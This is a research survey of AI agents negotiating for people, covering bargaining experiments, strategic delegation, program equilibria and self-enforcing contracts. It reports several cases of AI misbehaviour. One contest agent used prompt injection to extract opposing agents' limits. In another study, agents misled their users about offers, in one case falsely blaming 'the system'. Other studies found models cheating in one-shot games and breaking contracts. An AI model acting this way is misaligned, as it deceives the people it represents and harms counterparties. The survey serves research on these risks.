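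The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and one asked Claude not to haggle because he wanted his co-workers to think he was nice. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and it benefits commercially if people believe better models are worth paying for. Random assignment makes it harder for this interest to distort the comparison between Opus and Haiku, but it doesn't show that the gap would be the same if strangers were trading or if the models came from different companies.

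### When one side has a better agent

A fifth of the price can be more than the whole gain from a deal. The mother receives £6 a day for traffic that costs her £5, so she gains £1. If a weaker agent got her a fifth less, she would receive £4.80 and be worse off than with no deal. An agent given her £5 minimum would refuse, but then she would gain nothing. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research in which sellers with weak agents made up to 14% less profit than sellers in evenly matched negotiations.

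The people with weaker agents in Anthropic's market didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's.

Anthropic concludes that people who end up worse off might not realise it. The evidence is thin, because with only 28 people a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with no preference for Opus and also with quite a strong one. People may also have cared more about what they took home than about paying two dollars extra for it. Still, relying on customers' complaints to reveal a bad agent would be unwise. A better check would be to give several agents the same item to sell and compare the prices they get.

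Competition over the quality of agents can also waste the surplus. Suppose the stronger model costs an extra dollar per deal. On Anthropic's estimates, a seller who upgrades gains $1.68 after paying for it and a buyer who upgrades gains $1.45, so both have a reason to upgrade. But once both have upgraded, the price is only 23 cents higher than when both had weak agents, which leaves the seller 77 cents worse off and the buyer $1.23 worse off. The upgrades are worth their cost to the two sides together only if the stronger agents find deals that the weaker ones would have missed, so it matters whether the two additional deals per person in Anthropic's market were new.

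On the street, the firm could pay for the upgrade more easily than the mother, because it bargains with thousands of households and can spread the cost over all of them, while she has only one or two deals. Publicly funded agents could narrow this gap if they were about as good as the firm's.

### How much the instructions matter

People using the same model may get different results if they instruct it differently, but there was no clear benefit from telling Claude to bargain hard in Anthropic's experiment. Some employees did this, including one who asked it to "lowball at first". Sellers who asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named much higher asking prices in their interviews. After adjusting for those prices, Anthropic found only a small difference that was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining paid no less than others.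 The experiment had only 69 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

A much larger experiment found that an agent's manner does matter. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then met in pairs for about 180,000 negotiations over things like the price of a chair, a tenancy and an employment contract. A language model rated how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they earned fewer points per deal in the tenancy and job negotiations. Dominant agents got better terms, but their negotiations failed more often.

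A tough agent can cost the other side more than it costs its own principal. Suppose two parties are bargaining over a surplus of £5. A friendly agent takes half and reaches a deal 90% of the time, so it earns its principal £2.25 on average. A tough agent takes 60% but reaches a deal only 70% of the time, so it earns £2.10. The tough agent's principal loses 15p and may never notice, but the other side's average falls from £2.25 to £1.40. If the tough agent earned slightly more than the friendly one, the principal would have good reason to choose it, even though most of the damage would fall on the other side.

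The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results, because warmth wasn't assigned at random and people who write friendly instructions may also write more careful ones. But the link held across several kinds of negotiation, and the warm agents also asked more questions, which could plausibly help them find trades that suit both sides.

One entrant's agent avoided ordinary bargaining by using prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages that got opposing agents to reveal what they would accept. It then pressed for those terms. In an early analysis it claimed more value than any other agent, though opposing agents rated it among the worst to deal with. If the firm could do this to the mother's agent, it would learn that she would accept £5 and could offer her a penny more. The deal would go through without the bluffing at issue in the theorems, but the firm would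 take nearly all of her share. Someone who measured only the total surplus would count this as a success.

Even people who want the same thing can get different results from their agents. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra 2025), each participant wrote instructions for a buying agent and a selling agent that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy a similar car for $22,000, so any price in between divided a $4,000 surplus between them. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and they earned more money the more surplus their agents won.

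An agent's results depended partly on the person instructing it. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the differences in outcomes, and the content of their instructions explained 63%. According to *Agentic Interactions*, gender and personality helped to predict the results even though the agents knew neither, and some of their effects were the opposite of those seen when people bargain with each other. These traits must have influenced the agents through the instructions people wrote. Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and see it as a new source of inequality. Delegation didn't make outcomes more equal, since results varied at least as much between AI agents as between people who haggled for themselves.

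Imas and colleagues also found that better models made little difference, which is nearly the reverse of Anthropic's result. The way people gave their instructions may explain part of the difference. The car buyers and sellers had to write a strategy themselves, so those who wrote poorly gave their agents poor instructions. Anthropic's employees answered questions from Claude, which could ask about anything they had left out. If so, a good interview might be a simple remedy for unequal machine fluency, and a public agent should include one. But Anthropic tested only whether aggressive instructions mattered, and people's skill may have affected their results in ways it did not examine.

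### Principals who stay involved

An agent that checks in with its principal should make fewer mistakes like the second snowboard. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested how such contact affects the bargaining. They ran 11,200 negotiations between pairs of agents, covering seven games and eight models. In some, an agent had only a written description of its principal's wishes. In others, it could consult a user, played by another language model, and needed the user's consent before closing a deal. Only one side had a user.

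The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was largest in simple contests over money: 36% in a single-item sale and 26% in a game about dividing $100. It disappeared in two games where the players divided several kinds of goods and could both benefit from the right trades. So the users seem to have helped their agents claim more of the surplus, but there is little sign that they increased it. This fits *Choose Your Agent*, where people who kept control over their offers did not increase the total surplus.

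This gain came from the user's information and guidance. A user who answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing. A user who briefed the agent thoroughly at the start and then used stock phrases gained 7%, about half as much as one who stayed involved throughout.

In 14.3% of the games with a user, the agent misled the user at least once, usually by misreporting the negotiation. One agent pushed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, which the seller had never said. Another promised its user a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and blamed "the system". Agents with a user also misled or improperly pressed the other side in 5.5% of games, compared with 2.6% for agents without one. None of this earned the agents more money. The share of games in which an agent misled its user ranged from under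 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The users were simulated, so real people might catch more or fewer of these errors. But the errors weaken the obvious safeguard of requiring an agent to ask its principal before it accepts an offer. The mother's consent protects her only if she knows what the offer is and what the firm has said, and the users in this experiment could not read the messages between the agents. Showing a principal the actual offers next to her agent's summary would help.

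### From two or three parties to many

Most of these negotiations had only two sides. Anthropic's market had 69 participants, but each sale needed the agreement of just one buyer and one seller. Players in the chip game met in threes, but each trade involved only two of them. Albayaydh and Zhao tested a task in which three agents all had to agree on how to divide five jobs, and the agents succeeded in only one of 24 attempts. They had six rounds to settle on exactly the same list, they used a small model, and a programming error gave them the wrong instructions for the condition being tested. The result is therefore weak evidence about what better agents could do.

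In a barter experiment that Imas and Krishnan describe in an essay on whether AI agents will need money, language models managed to trade for what they wanted when there were few of them, but with eight to twelve agents, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Each agent starts with one good, wants a different one, and can take one action per round. Two agents who want each other's goods can swap, but if there are twelve agents with random wants, the owner of the good you want has only a one in eleven chance of wanting yours. Otherwise, you have to find a chain of trades. If you have apples and want a chicken, for example, you might first trade for a toothbrush because the chicken farmer wants one.

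Imas and Krishnan then tried several remedies. Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Letting the agents give each other IOUs didn't help much either, and the agents never used the IOUs as money, even though they could explain in conversation why that would be a good idea. When Imas and Krishnan set up an exchange where agents could buy and sell for money, every agent got what it wanted. An agent no longer had to find another whose wants matched its own, so the work grew roughly in line with the number of agents rather than the number of possible pairs.

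The planner's poor result is puzzling, because an ordinary computer program that knew what every agent had and wanted could have matched the goods to the agents almost instantly. The planner's failure probably reflects the language models or the rules of the experiment more than any general weakness of planning. The exchange worked under ideal conditions, and its prices never changed in the run with eight agents. The experiment therefore shows that agents can need an institution that somebody else has built, but not how they would divide the surplus if they had to bargain over prices.

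The street's residents already use money, so they don't face the barter problem. An exchange could help the van's driver compare what parallel streets charge, but it would not solve the developer's problem with holdouts, because nobody else can sell him a particular household's consent.

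## Strategic delegation: when it pays to misinstruct one's own agent

The owner of the end house doesn't mind the vans, but she could tell her agent that diesel fumes give her headaches and that she won't accept less than £4 a day. The agent would then sincerely hold out for £4, and a program that inspected it would find no bluff, because the only lie is the one she told the agent. If the mother and the neighbour ask for just the £5 and £2 that the vans cost them, paying all three households would cost the firm £11, which is still £1 less than its £12 detour, so the lie can earn her £4 a day. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing a representative whose goals differ from one's own, or instructing one to pursue different goals, because this changes how others respond.

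### An agent that cannot give way

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) noticed that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. He imagines a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to him. If the buyer just says that he won't go higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a binding bet with somebody else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he really would refuse it. A seller who would rather take $16,000 than keep the house has to accept.

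A principal can use an agent, instead of a bet, to commit to a bargaining position. A board of directors can authorise its agent to spend at most $16,000 and then not meet for months, so that the agent can't pay more. A principal can also use an agent that has its own reasons to be stubborn. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist can because it has to protect its reputation in later cases.

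Schelling observed that the advantage goes to the side that can point to many other negotiations in which a concession would hurt it. This favours the delivery firm over the mother. The firm can plausibly refuse to pay her £8 on the grounds that thousands of other households would then ask for the same. She can't make a similar argument, because she is bargaining over only one street.

The tactic also fails if the other side can't see the commitment. The seller might pay the other party to the bet a small sum to release the buyer from it. And if the seller has made a similar bet that he will not accept less than $19,000, the sale both men wanted doesn't happen.

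### Dividing £10

Suppose two principals have £10 to divide, and each sends either a moderate agent or a tough one. Two moderate agents split the money evenly. A tough agent gets £7 against a moderate one, and two tough agents never agree. In each cell of the table, the first amount goes to the principal who chooses the row and the second goes to the other principal.

| | Other side sends a moderate agent | Other side sends a tough agent |
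|---|---|---|
| Send a moderate agent | £5, £5 | £3, £7 |
| Send a tough agent | £7, £3 | £0, £0 |

The even split is unstable, because either principal could gain £2 by switching to a tough agent. But if the other side's agent is already tough, a principal earns nothing with a tough agent and £3 with a moderate one. So there are two stable outcomes, each with one tough agent and one moderate agent, and each principal would prefer to have the tough one.

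If the principals choose at the same time and nothing distinguishes them, neither knows who should give way. In the symmetric equilibrium, each sends a tough agent with some probability $p$, and $p$ has to make both kinds of agent equally good:

$$7(1-p) = 3p + 5(1-p)$$

This gives $p = 0.4$, so both agents are tough, and the deal fails, 16% of the time. Each principal expects £4.20, 80p less than if both had sent moderate agents.

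In Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, some deals fail because the parties have private information about their values. These deals fail even though nobody has such information and everyone knows that there is £10 to share. More capable agents would not help, since each agent already does exactly what its principal chose it to do.

### Managers who chase sales

In the 1980s, economists found similar behaviour in companies. *Managerial delegation theory revisited* credits Vickers (1985), Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas (1987) with explaining why owners who care only about profit might hire managers who pursue something else. In Fershtman and Judd's model, from *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, each owner first decides how much to reward her manager for profit and how much for sales. The managers then compete, each knowing how the other is paid.

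For example, suppose two companies make the same chemical for £30 a tonne, and the market price in pounds is 60 minus the number of tonnes they make between them. If both managers maximise profit, each company makes 10 tonnes, the price is £40 a tonne and each company makes a profit of £100.

Now one owner rewards her manager partly for sales, so that he acts as if a tonne cost only £22.50. He makes 15 tonnes, and his rival, who still maximises profit, cuts back to 7.5. The price falls to £37.50. The first company's profit rises to £112.50, even though its manager is no longer trying to maximise it. Making 15 tonnes would have lowered the company's profit if the rival had not cut back from 10.

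But the other owner can do the same. In equilibrium, both managers act as if a tonne cost £24. Each makes 12 tonnes, the price falls to £36 and each company earns only £72. Both owners have hurt themselves, although their customers get more of the chemical at a lower price.

Fershtman and Judd found that when companies compete by setting prices instead of quantities, owners do the reverse and reward managers for keeping sales low, because a manager who keeps his price high encourages his rivals to raise theirs. Sklivas (1987) found the same pattern. Price competition comes to resemble collusion, so customers lose in this case. A principal who misinstructs her agent therefore has to predict how the others will respond. She benefits from making the agent more aggressive if they will back off, and gentler if they will be gentle in return.

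Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, add that the difference between price and quantity competition disappears if owners have enough control over what their managers want, for instance by tying a manager's rewards to the rival's profit as well as their own. Few owners have that much control over a person, but it is easier to get with an AI agent, which will pursue almost any goal its principal can describe.

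### When honest instructions are enough

The revelation principle, used earlier to explain why faster haggling cannot beat the limits on bargaining, seems to imply that a principal need not misinstruct her agent. If a trusted proxy works out and plays her best strategy, however complicated the mechanism, she gains nothing by lying to it.

Consider an auction with two sealed bids, in which the higher bidder wins and pays what she bid. Each bidder values the item at somewhere between £0 and £100, with every amount equally likely. If the other person bids half of his value, her best reply is to bid half of hers, which few people would work out for themselves. A proxy can do it for her: she types in £60 and it bids £30. If her true value is $v$ and she reports $r$, she wins with probability $r/100$ and pays $r/2$, so she expects to gain

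$$\frac{r}{100}\left(v - \frac{r}{2}\right).$$

This is highest when $r = v$, so she should tell the proxy the truth.

The argument assumes that her report changes only what her own proxy does, so the other proxy still bids half of its own principal's value. This assumption fails for the chemical companies, because each owner's instructions change what the other manager does.

One could give every principal a further proxy that chooses the bargaining agent strategically on their behalf. The revelation principle implies that principals would then have no need to lie to their proxies, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the division of £10, each proxy would pick a tough agent 40% of the time, and 16% of deals would still fail.

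### Agents that learn from each other

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, asked what people should tell agents that learn by playing each other repeatedly. The agents minimise regret, which means that over many rounds each does about as well as if it had always played the single action that looks best in hindsight, judged by the preferences its user entered. Entering one's true preferences may still not be the best policy, because this comparison takes the other agents' actions as given, when in fact those agents are learning from how the user's agent plays.

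One of their examples is the game between the two chemical companies, in different units and with learning agents in place of the managers. Each owner types in her production cost. In equilibrium both type in £24 instead of the true £30, and each earns £72 instead of the £100 she would earn if both told the truth, as in Fershtman and Judd's model. But here neither agent needs to know the other's instructions, because each sees how much the other produces and adjusts its own output.

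Misreporting doesn't always hurt the users. In games like matching pennies, where one side wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, either user can gain by misreporting if the other is honest. If both misreport, they get the same payoffs as if both had been honest. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's games, both users end up better off than if they had been honest.

In a second-price auction, as in proxy bidding on eBay, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so people who bid for themselves do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021), Kolumbus and Nisan had two learning agents bid against each other in a long series of these auctions. When one user entered a value of £1 and the other entered 50p, the first user's agent soon won every time. If both agents had bid the values they were given, the price would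 have been 50p, but it averaged about 27p.

This happens because the losing agent stops learning. Once its rival always bids above 50p, every bid it can make earns nothing, so it has no reason to bid 50p rather than 10p. Its bids stay scattered across the whole range, and the winner pays whatever the loser happened to bid.

A user can exploit this by exaggerating to her own agent how much she values the item. Suppose it is worth 40p to her and 50p to her rival. If she tells her agent the truth, the agent loses almost every auction. If she says the item is worth £1 to her, the agent wins nearly every auction at about 27p, and she gains about 13p each time. The item then usually goes to the person who values it less.

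In a first-price auction, where the winner pays her own bid, the results are reversed. Users do best to tell their learning agents what the item is truly worth to them, although people bidding in person have good reason to bid less than that. The winning agent keeps trying lower bids. Whenever it bids too low, the losing agent has a chance to win, so the losing agent learns to bid close to its user's full value. The winner ends up paying roughly what the item is worth to the loser, which is the result a second-price auction was meant to produce.

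These results cover only two bidders whose values never change, and the theorem for first-price auctions applies only to a particular class of learning algorithms whose behaviour settles down. Kolumbus and Nisan expect a seller to lose less when there are many bidders. They also cite earlier work in which agents that began with a long period of random bidding reached the textbook outcome. The results don't cover a language model that bargains once over a van, because it has no series of auctions to learn from.

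Still, the sums can be large where such agents do operate. In a simulated auction of two advertising slots, the seller got 31% of the total value when users were honest. When both users chose their reports strategically, they colluded without communicating, and the seller got only 11%. A platform that lets agents into an honest mechanism should test the two together, because the mechanism's guarantee applies to people who bid for themselves.

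### Telling an agent too little

People can also distort a decision by leaving their agents half-informed. In *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Chen, Huang and Luo (2025) model two people whose agents settle a question by averaging their positions. Each agent starts with a guess about what people in general want, and moves towards its principal's real view as she tells it more. Telling it more takes effort, so each person weighs that effort against the risk of a decision she dislikes.

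Suppose two parents are choosing when vans must leave the street. Both want 5 p.m., but their agents assume 8 p.m. by default. With the cost function from Chen and colleagues' simulations, each parent discloses only enough to move her agent two-thirds of the way from 8 p.m. to 5 p.m., because she can rely partly on the other to make the case. Both agents therefore argue for 6 p.m., and the deadline is set an hour later than either parent wanted.

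If a shift worker who wants deliveries until 11 p.m. replaces one parent, each person has to counter the other, so both go eight-ninths of the way. Their agents argue for 5.20 p.m. and 10.40 p.m., and the average is 8 p.m., the same time the two would have agreed on by averaging their real wishes. In this model, delegation gives people who disagree the compromise they would have reached in person, but it prevents people who agree from getting what they both want.

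In the model generally, people in conflict reveal more than people who agree when their views are equally far from the agents' starting guess. Someone whose view is close to that guess reveals nothing. Chen and colleagues also prove that nobody tells her agent everything, but this is unsurprising because they assume that full disclosure would be infinitely burdensome. Agents never bring the decision closer to what the group wants overall than direct participation does. They can still be worthwhile when taking part is tiresome enough, and more so as it becomes easier to explain oneself to them.

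The model has only two people and one issue, and Chen and colleagues tested it by simulation, not on real users. It lets people withhold information but not lie. If the shift worker's agent argues for 11 p.m. and the decision is an average, the parent could get her 5 p.m. by having her agent demand 11 a.m. The shift worker would then have a reason to exaggerate too. Free riding has a simpler remedy in this example, because an agent that interviews each parent briefly and well makes it easier to tell it the truth.

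### Changing the game before the agents meet

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that choosing an agent is itself a game, which people play before their agents meet. Each person picks a model, instructions and tools, and how well these work depends on what the others pick. They want a mediator, such as the platform that hosts the agents, to intervene at this stage. The division of £10 shows how their proposals would work, though the example is not theirs.

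The mediator could ban tough agents, which gives each side £5, or charge a fee for using them. With a £3 fee, a principal who sends a tough agent against a moderate one earns £4, less than the £5 she would get by sending a moderate agent too. If both sides send tough agents, she loses money. Everybody would therefore choose moderate agents, and nobody would pay the fee. Even a £1 fee would reduce the share of failed deals from 16% to 4%.

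Or the mediator could toss a coin and privately advise one principal to be tough and the other to be moderate. Both have a reason to comply. The first gets £7 instead of £5 by following the advice, and the second gets £3 instead of nothing. No deal fails, and before the toss each side expects £5. (Somebody who has just lost the toss may find this less appealing.)

Madmon and Tennenholtz's other tool is information. A platform often knows more than its users do, for example about what customers like, and can help them choose better agents by revealing some of what it knows. In the division of £10, the principals don't know only each other's choice. If the platform revealed that, nobody would send a tough agent against another tough agent already in place, but whoever chose first would take £7.

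A mediator that raises the combined payoff can still leave someone worse off. In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, one side can equip its agent with a pricing tool that improves the deal but shifts bargaining power towards that side. Banning the tool raises the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the payoff of the side that loses the tool from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that this may be unfair and suggest that a mediator could promise to make nobody worse off.

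Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested their ideas on data from bargaining between language models. The data gave the average payoff for every pairing of 13 models, all now old, and the game was each side's choice of model. Without intervention, the two sides would settle on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Restricting both to Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11%. Recommending a pair of models, with vouchers for those who followed the advice, raised it by about 30%, or about 20% after subtracting the cost of the vouchers.

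The Gemini result holds only if the mediator also excludes one outdated Gemini model. If that model is available, there is another equilibrium in which both sides choose it and do worse than with no restriction. The calculations also treat average benchmark payoffs as exact, and small errors could change which models people would choose. A platform would need much better data to be confident that it was helping users. It would also need users to trust that it recommended a model for their benefit, not because it sells that model.

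### Visible orders, secret swaps and limits on toughness

The benefit of misinstructing an agent depends first on whether the other side can find out about the instruction. If the mother orders her agent to refuse anything under £9, but the firm makes every household the same offer and never learns of her order, she will only lose deals. This may be one reason telling Claude to bargain hard brought no clear benefit in Anthropic's market.

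However, the firm could learn about her order without reading it. Its vans come every day, and after a week of refusals its agent may conclude that her agent won't accept £8, much as the learning agents discovered each other's false costs. If everybody knows that a certain model never drops its price, choosing it also reveals the principal's intentions, even if her instructions stay secret.

The instructions the other side sees must also be the ones the agent will follow. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers' contracts rarely change, but a firm could show the mother's agent very tough instructions and replace them a minute after the talks stalled. If she knows this, she should ignore the instructions and wait. Some users cannot even be sure which agent is representing them. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes how an AI service can pass a task to a cheaper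 model without the user seeing it. Agents that can read each other's code might solve part of this problem.

Strategic delegation conflicts here with the safeguards that protect principals from their agents' mistakes. An agent that has to consult the mother before it closes or abandons a deal is less likely to accept too little for her quiet. But it also can't credibly claim to be bound by its instructions, because the firm knows that the agent can ask her and she might give in. Schelling noted that a bargainer can benefit from being unable to receive messages. I would not expect many parents to give up control for that advantage over a sum like £6 a day, and a public agent should not make the choice for them.

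Providers could try to prevent the contest by refusing to offer tough agents. If they all refused, both sides would gain 80p in the division of £10. If only the mother's provider refused, the firm would send a tough agent every time and she would get £3. Each provider therefore has a commercial reason to keep offering the setting, and a limit makes sense mainly where one platform or regulator can impose it on both sides. A platform's limit would still apply only to agents that bargain on that platform.

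Such a limit also wouldn't prevent the end house owner's lie. She can tell even a moderate agent that the vans cost her £4 a day, and it will bargain reasonably on the basis of that false number. A provider could refuse to act on large claims without evidence, but headaches are hard to document, so the rule would also burden the mother, whose £5 claim is true.

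## Credible commitment between agents

The firm's promise to keep its vans off the street after eight in the evening is too small to take to court, and using agents doesn't make it more reliable. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent language models consistently cheated in one-off games where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats.

Software can offer assurances that people can't. An agent can share the code that will make its decisions, whereas nobody can directly inspect a person's intentions. It can bind its later actions by putting money under the control of a program that neither side can alter. It may even be able to prove that it has erased a secret, while a person can only promise not to reveal one. ARIA calls abilities like these "AI advantage".

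### Cooperating with a copy

Suppose part of the street is only wide enough for one vehicle. The firm has agreed to drive slowly there, and the household has agreed not to park there. Each would save itself some trouble by cheating, whatever the other does. In the table, the first amount goes to the firm.

| | Household keeps its word | Household cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its word | £3, £3 | £0, £5 |
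| Firm cheats | £5, £0 | £1, £1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides meet only once, both cheat and get £1, although they could have had £3.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes games in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program can read the other's code before it acts. One program, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

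If both sides submit CliqueBot, each program finds that the two texts match and keeps its word, so both sides get £3. If the firm submits anything else, the household's program finds a difference and cheats, which leaves the firm with at most £1. Neither side can gain by changing its program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

But an extra space is enough to make the two texts differ. If two software companies each wrote a program on this principle, the programs would not match character for character, so the companies' customers would still cheat each other. A security update would have to reach both sides simultaneously. The code being compared also could not include instructions specific to one principal.

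Even when the texts match, nothing forces people to choose this program. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual cheating is still an equilibrium. If the household submits a program that always cheats, the firm can do no better than cheat too.

### Looking for a proof

A more tolerant program, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), doesn't require the other program to be written in a particular way. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Other programs can't exploit it as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

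Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs*, showed that two of these programs cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is high enough, even though each needs proof that the other will cooperate. If there were a proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both programs cooperate" is true if it is provable. The proof system can derive this from the programs' code. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, it can also prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it.

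This works for short programs written for the purpose. Nobody can prove anything similar about a large language model, whose decisions come from billions of numbers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore also studied programs with only partial information about each other, such as an agent might get by questioning another or knowing its model family. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs that could see more of each other could sustain more cooperation. Cooperation also spread further when successful programs multiplied at the expense of unsuccessful ones.

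### Language models that read each other's programs

An agent based on a language model could keep its workings private and write a short program for the deal. The other side's model would then read the code and judge what the program will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models this way, as approximate interpreters of code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read such programs. They asked models whether each of 239 programs written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and the programs' telling names, and 84% of the time when they had replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Newer models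 would probably do better. But the test programs came from a public library and had not been written to fool a language model, whereas a firm that wanted to cheat would look for code that the household's model misreads.

Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds. Some agents aimed only to maximise their payoff, some had to do so without deception, and others could deceive whenever it helped. The deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents.

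It is less clear that reading code was the reason. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round, and later relied more on how the opponent had behaved. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move. Tit-for-tat also works between players who can't read each other's code, provided they keep meeting. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner modelled which agents would spread over time, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the purely selfish type always won.

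### Many possible bargains

In *A Commitment Folk Theorem*, Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) consider two players whose promises can depend on each other's promises. They prove that any feasible outcome can then be an equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as each could guarantee alone. Commitments can therefore support many outcomes besides fair cooperation.

On the narrow street, each side can guarantee itself £1 by cheating. Suppose the household's program always keeps its word, while the firm's program cheats 60% of the time. If either side submits a different program, the other's program cheats every time. The household expects £1.20 and the firm expects £4.20. This is an equilibrium too, because the household would get at most £1 by changing its program.

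The ability to make commitments does not determine how the parties divide the surplus. They still have to agree on which programs to submit, and each would like to be the first to publish an irrevocable program that unfairly favors itself. Better security won't remove this contest, which Schelling described.

### A milder breakdown

In the division of £10, both agents are tough 16% of the time and fail to reach a deal, so each principal expects £4.20. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether principals can change their agents' instructions so that neither ends up worse off, without first agreeing on who should give way.

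Suppose the principals agree that if the talks fail, an arbitrator will keep £6 and give them £2 each. If the agents are tough exactly as often as before, each principal now expects

$$£4.20 + 0.16 \times £2 = £4.52.$$

Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change safe because it doesn't depend on predicting how the agents will play. The agents act as they would have before the change, and the result is at least as good for both principals.

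But the agents must ignore the £2. If they take it into account, being tough becomes less risky, and the probability that an agent is tough in the symmetric equilibrium rises from 40% to 67%. The talks then fail 44% of the time, and each principal expects £3.67, less than when failure was worth nothing.

Both principals therefore have to agree to instruct their agents to act as if a breakdown were still worth zero. Each has a reason to break this agreement, because an agent that is always tough would earn £5 on average against one that follows it. If the agents' code is readable, the principals could solve this problem by having the arbitrator pay only if both agents contain the agreed instruction. A principal who secretly changed her agent would then lose the protection of the milder breakdown.

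### Selling a secret

Suppose an engineer has invented a route-planning method that would save a delivery firm £100 a day. The firm won't pay until it knows that the method works, but once she has explained it, the firm can use it without paying. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. A confidentiality agreement helps only if she can later prove in court that the firm used her idea.

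Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose letting two AI agents make the deal inside secure hardware, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. The hardware can also prove which program it is running, so the engineer can check that nobody has replaced the program she agreed to.

Her agent explains the method to the firm's agent, which tests it on the firm's routes and makes an offer. If the agents agree, the hardware releases the method to the firm and the payment to her. If they don't, it erases everything, so nobody at the firm sees the method.

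In the researchers' model, this solves the problem completely as long as the secret isn't too valuable for the hardware to protect. For a more valuable secret, revealing part of it is still better than revealing nothing. When the model allows for agents that make mistakes, limits on what the agents may pay or accept preserve most of the benefit.

ARIA describes a more everyday use of what it calls verifiable forgetting, in which a loan applicant could show a lender her financial history and know that it was deleted after the decision. On the street, a program could confirm from a medical record that the child has asthma, tell the firm only that, and delete the record.

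Erasing the method doesn't erase everything the firm has learned. If its agent offers £90 a day and the engineer refuses, the firm may infer from the failed deal that a better method exists and is worth looking for. The proof of erasure also covers only the copy inside the hardware, not any copy made earlier.

Secure hardware may have flaws. ARIA considers it practical already but less secure than newer cryptography that could do similar jobs. That cryptography is still too cumbersome for many uses. ARIA suggests secure hardware for interactions where little money is at stake. An interaction involving a child's medical record might meet that standard, though her mother may consider the stakes high.

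### Contracts that enforce themselves

Agents have to keep many of their promises over weeks. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had language models negotiate catering contracts and then carry them out while prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries went missing. The agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, and kept doing so even when the contracts became easier to fulfil.

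Telling the agents not to cheat, or giving them institutional incentives to comply, reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents also earned substantially less. A firm therefore has a reason to leave such instructions out, which gives the household a reason to demand proof that they are there.

It may be easier to check an agent's actions than its instructions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a system in which an agent must prove that each action complies with the contract. A gatekeeper program checks the proof before letting the action through, so the contract holds even if the agent is malicious. For example, the program can hold a payment until the agent proves that it has done the work, then release the payment without asking the customer again. Both sides still have to trust whoever runs the gatekeeper.

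Smart contracts are meant to remove that third party. They are programs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, and move money automatically when certain conditions are met. In ARIA's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the researcher Samuele Marro reports that his team's agents can design useful agreements and turn them into smart contracts. He says nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement, but he gives no figures.

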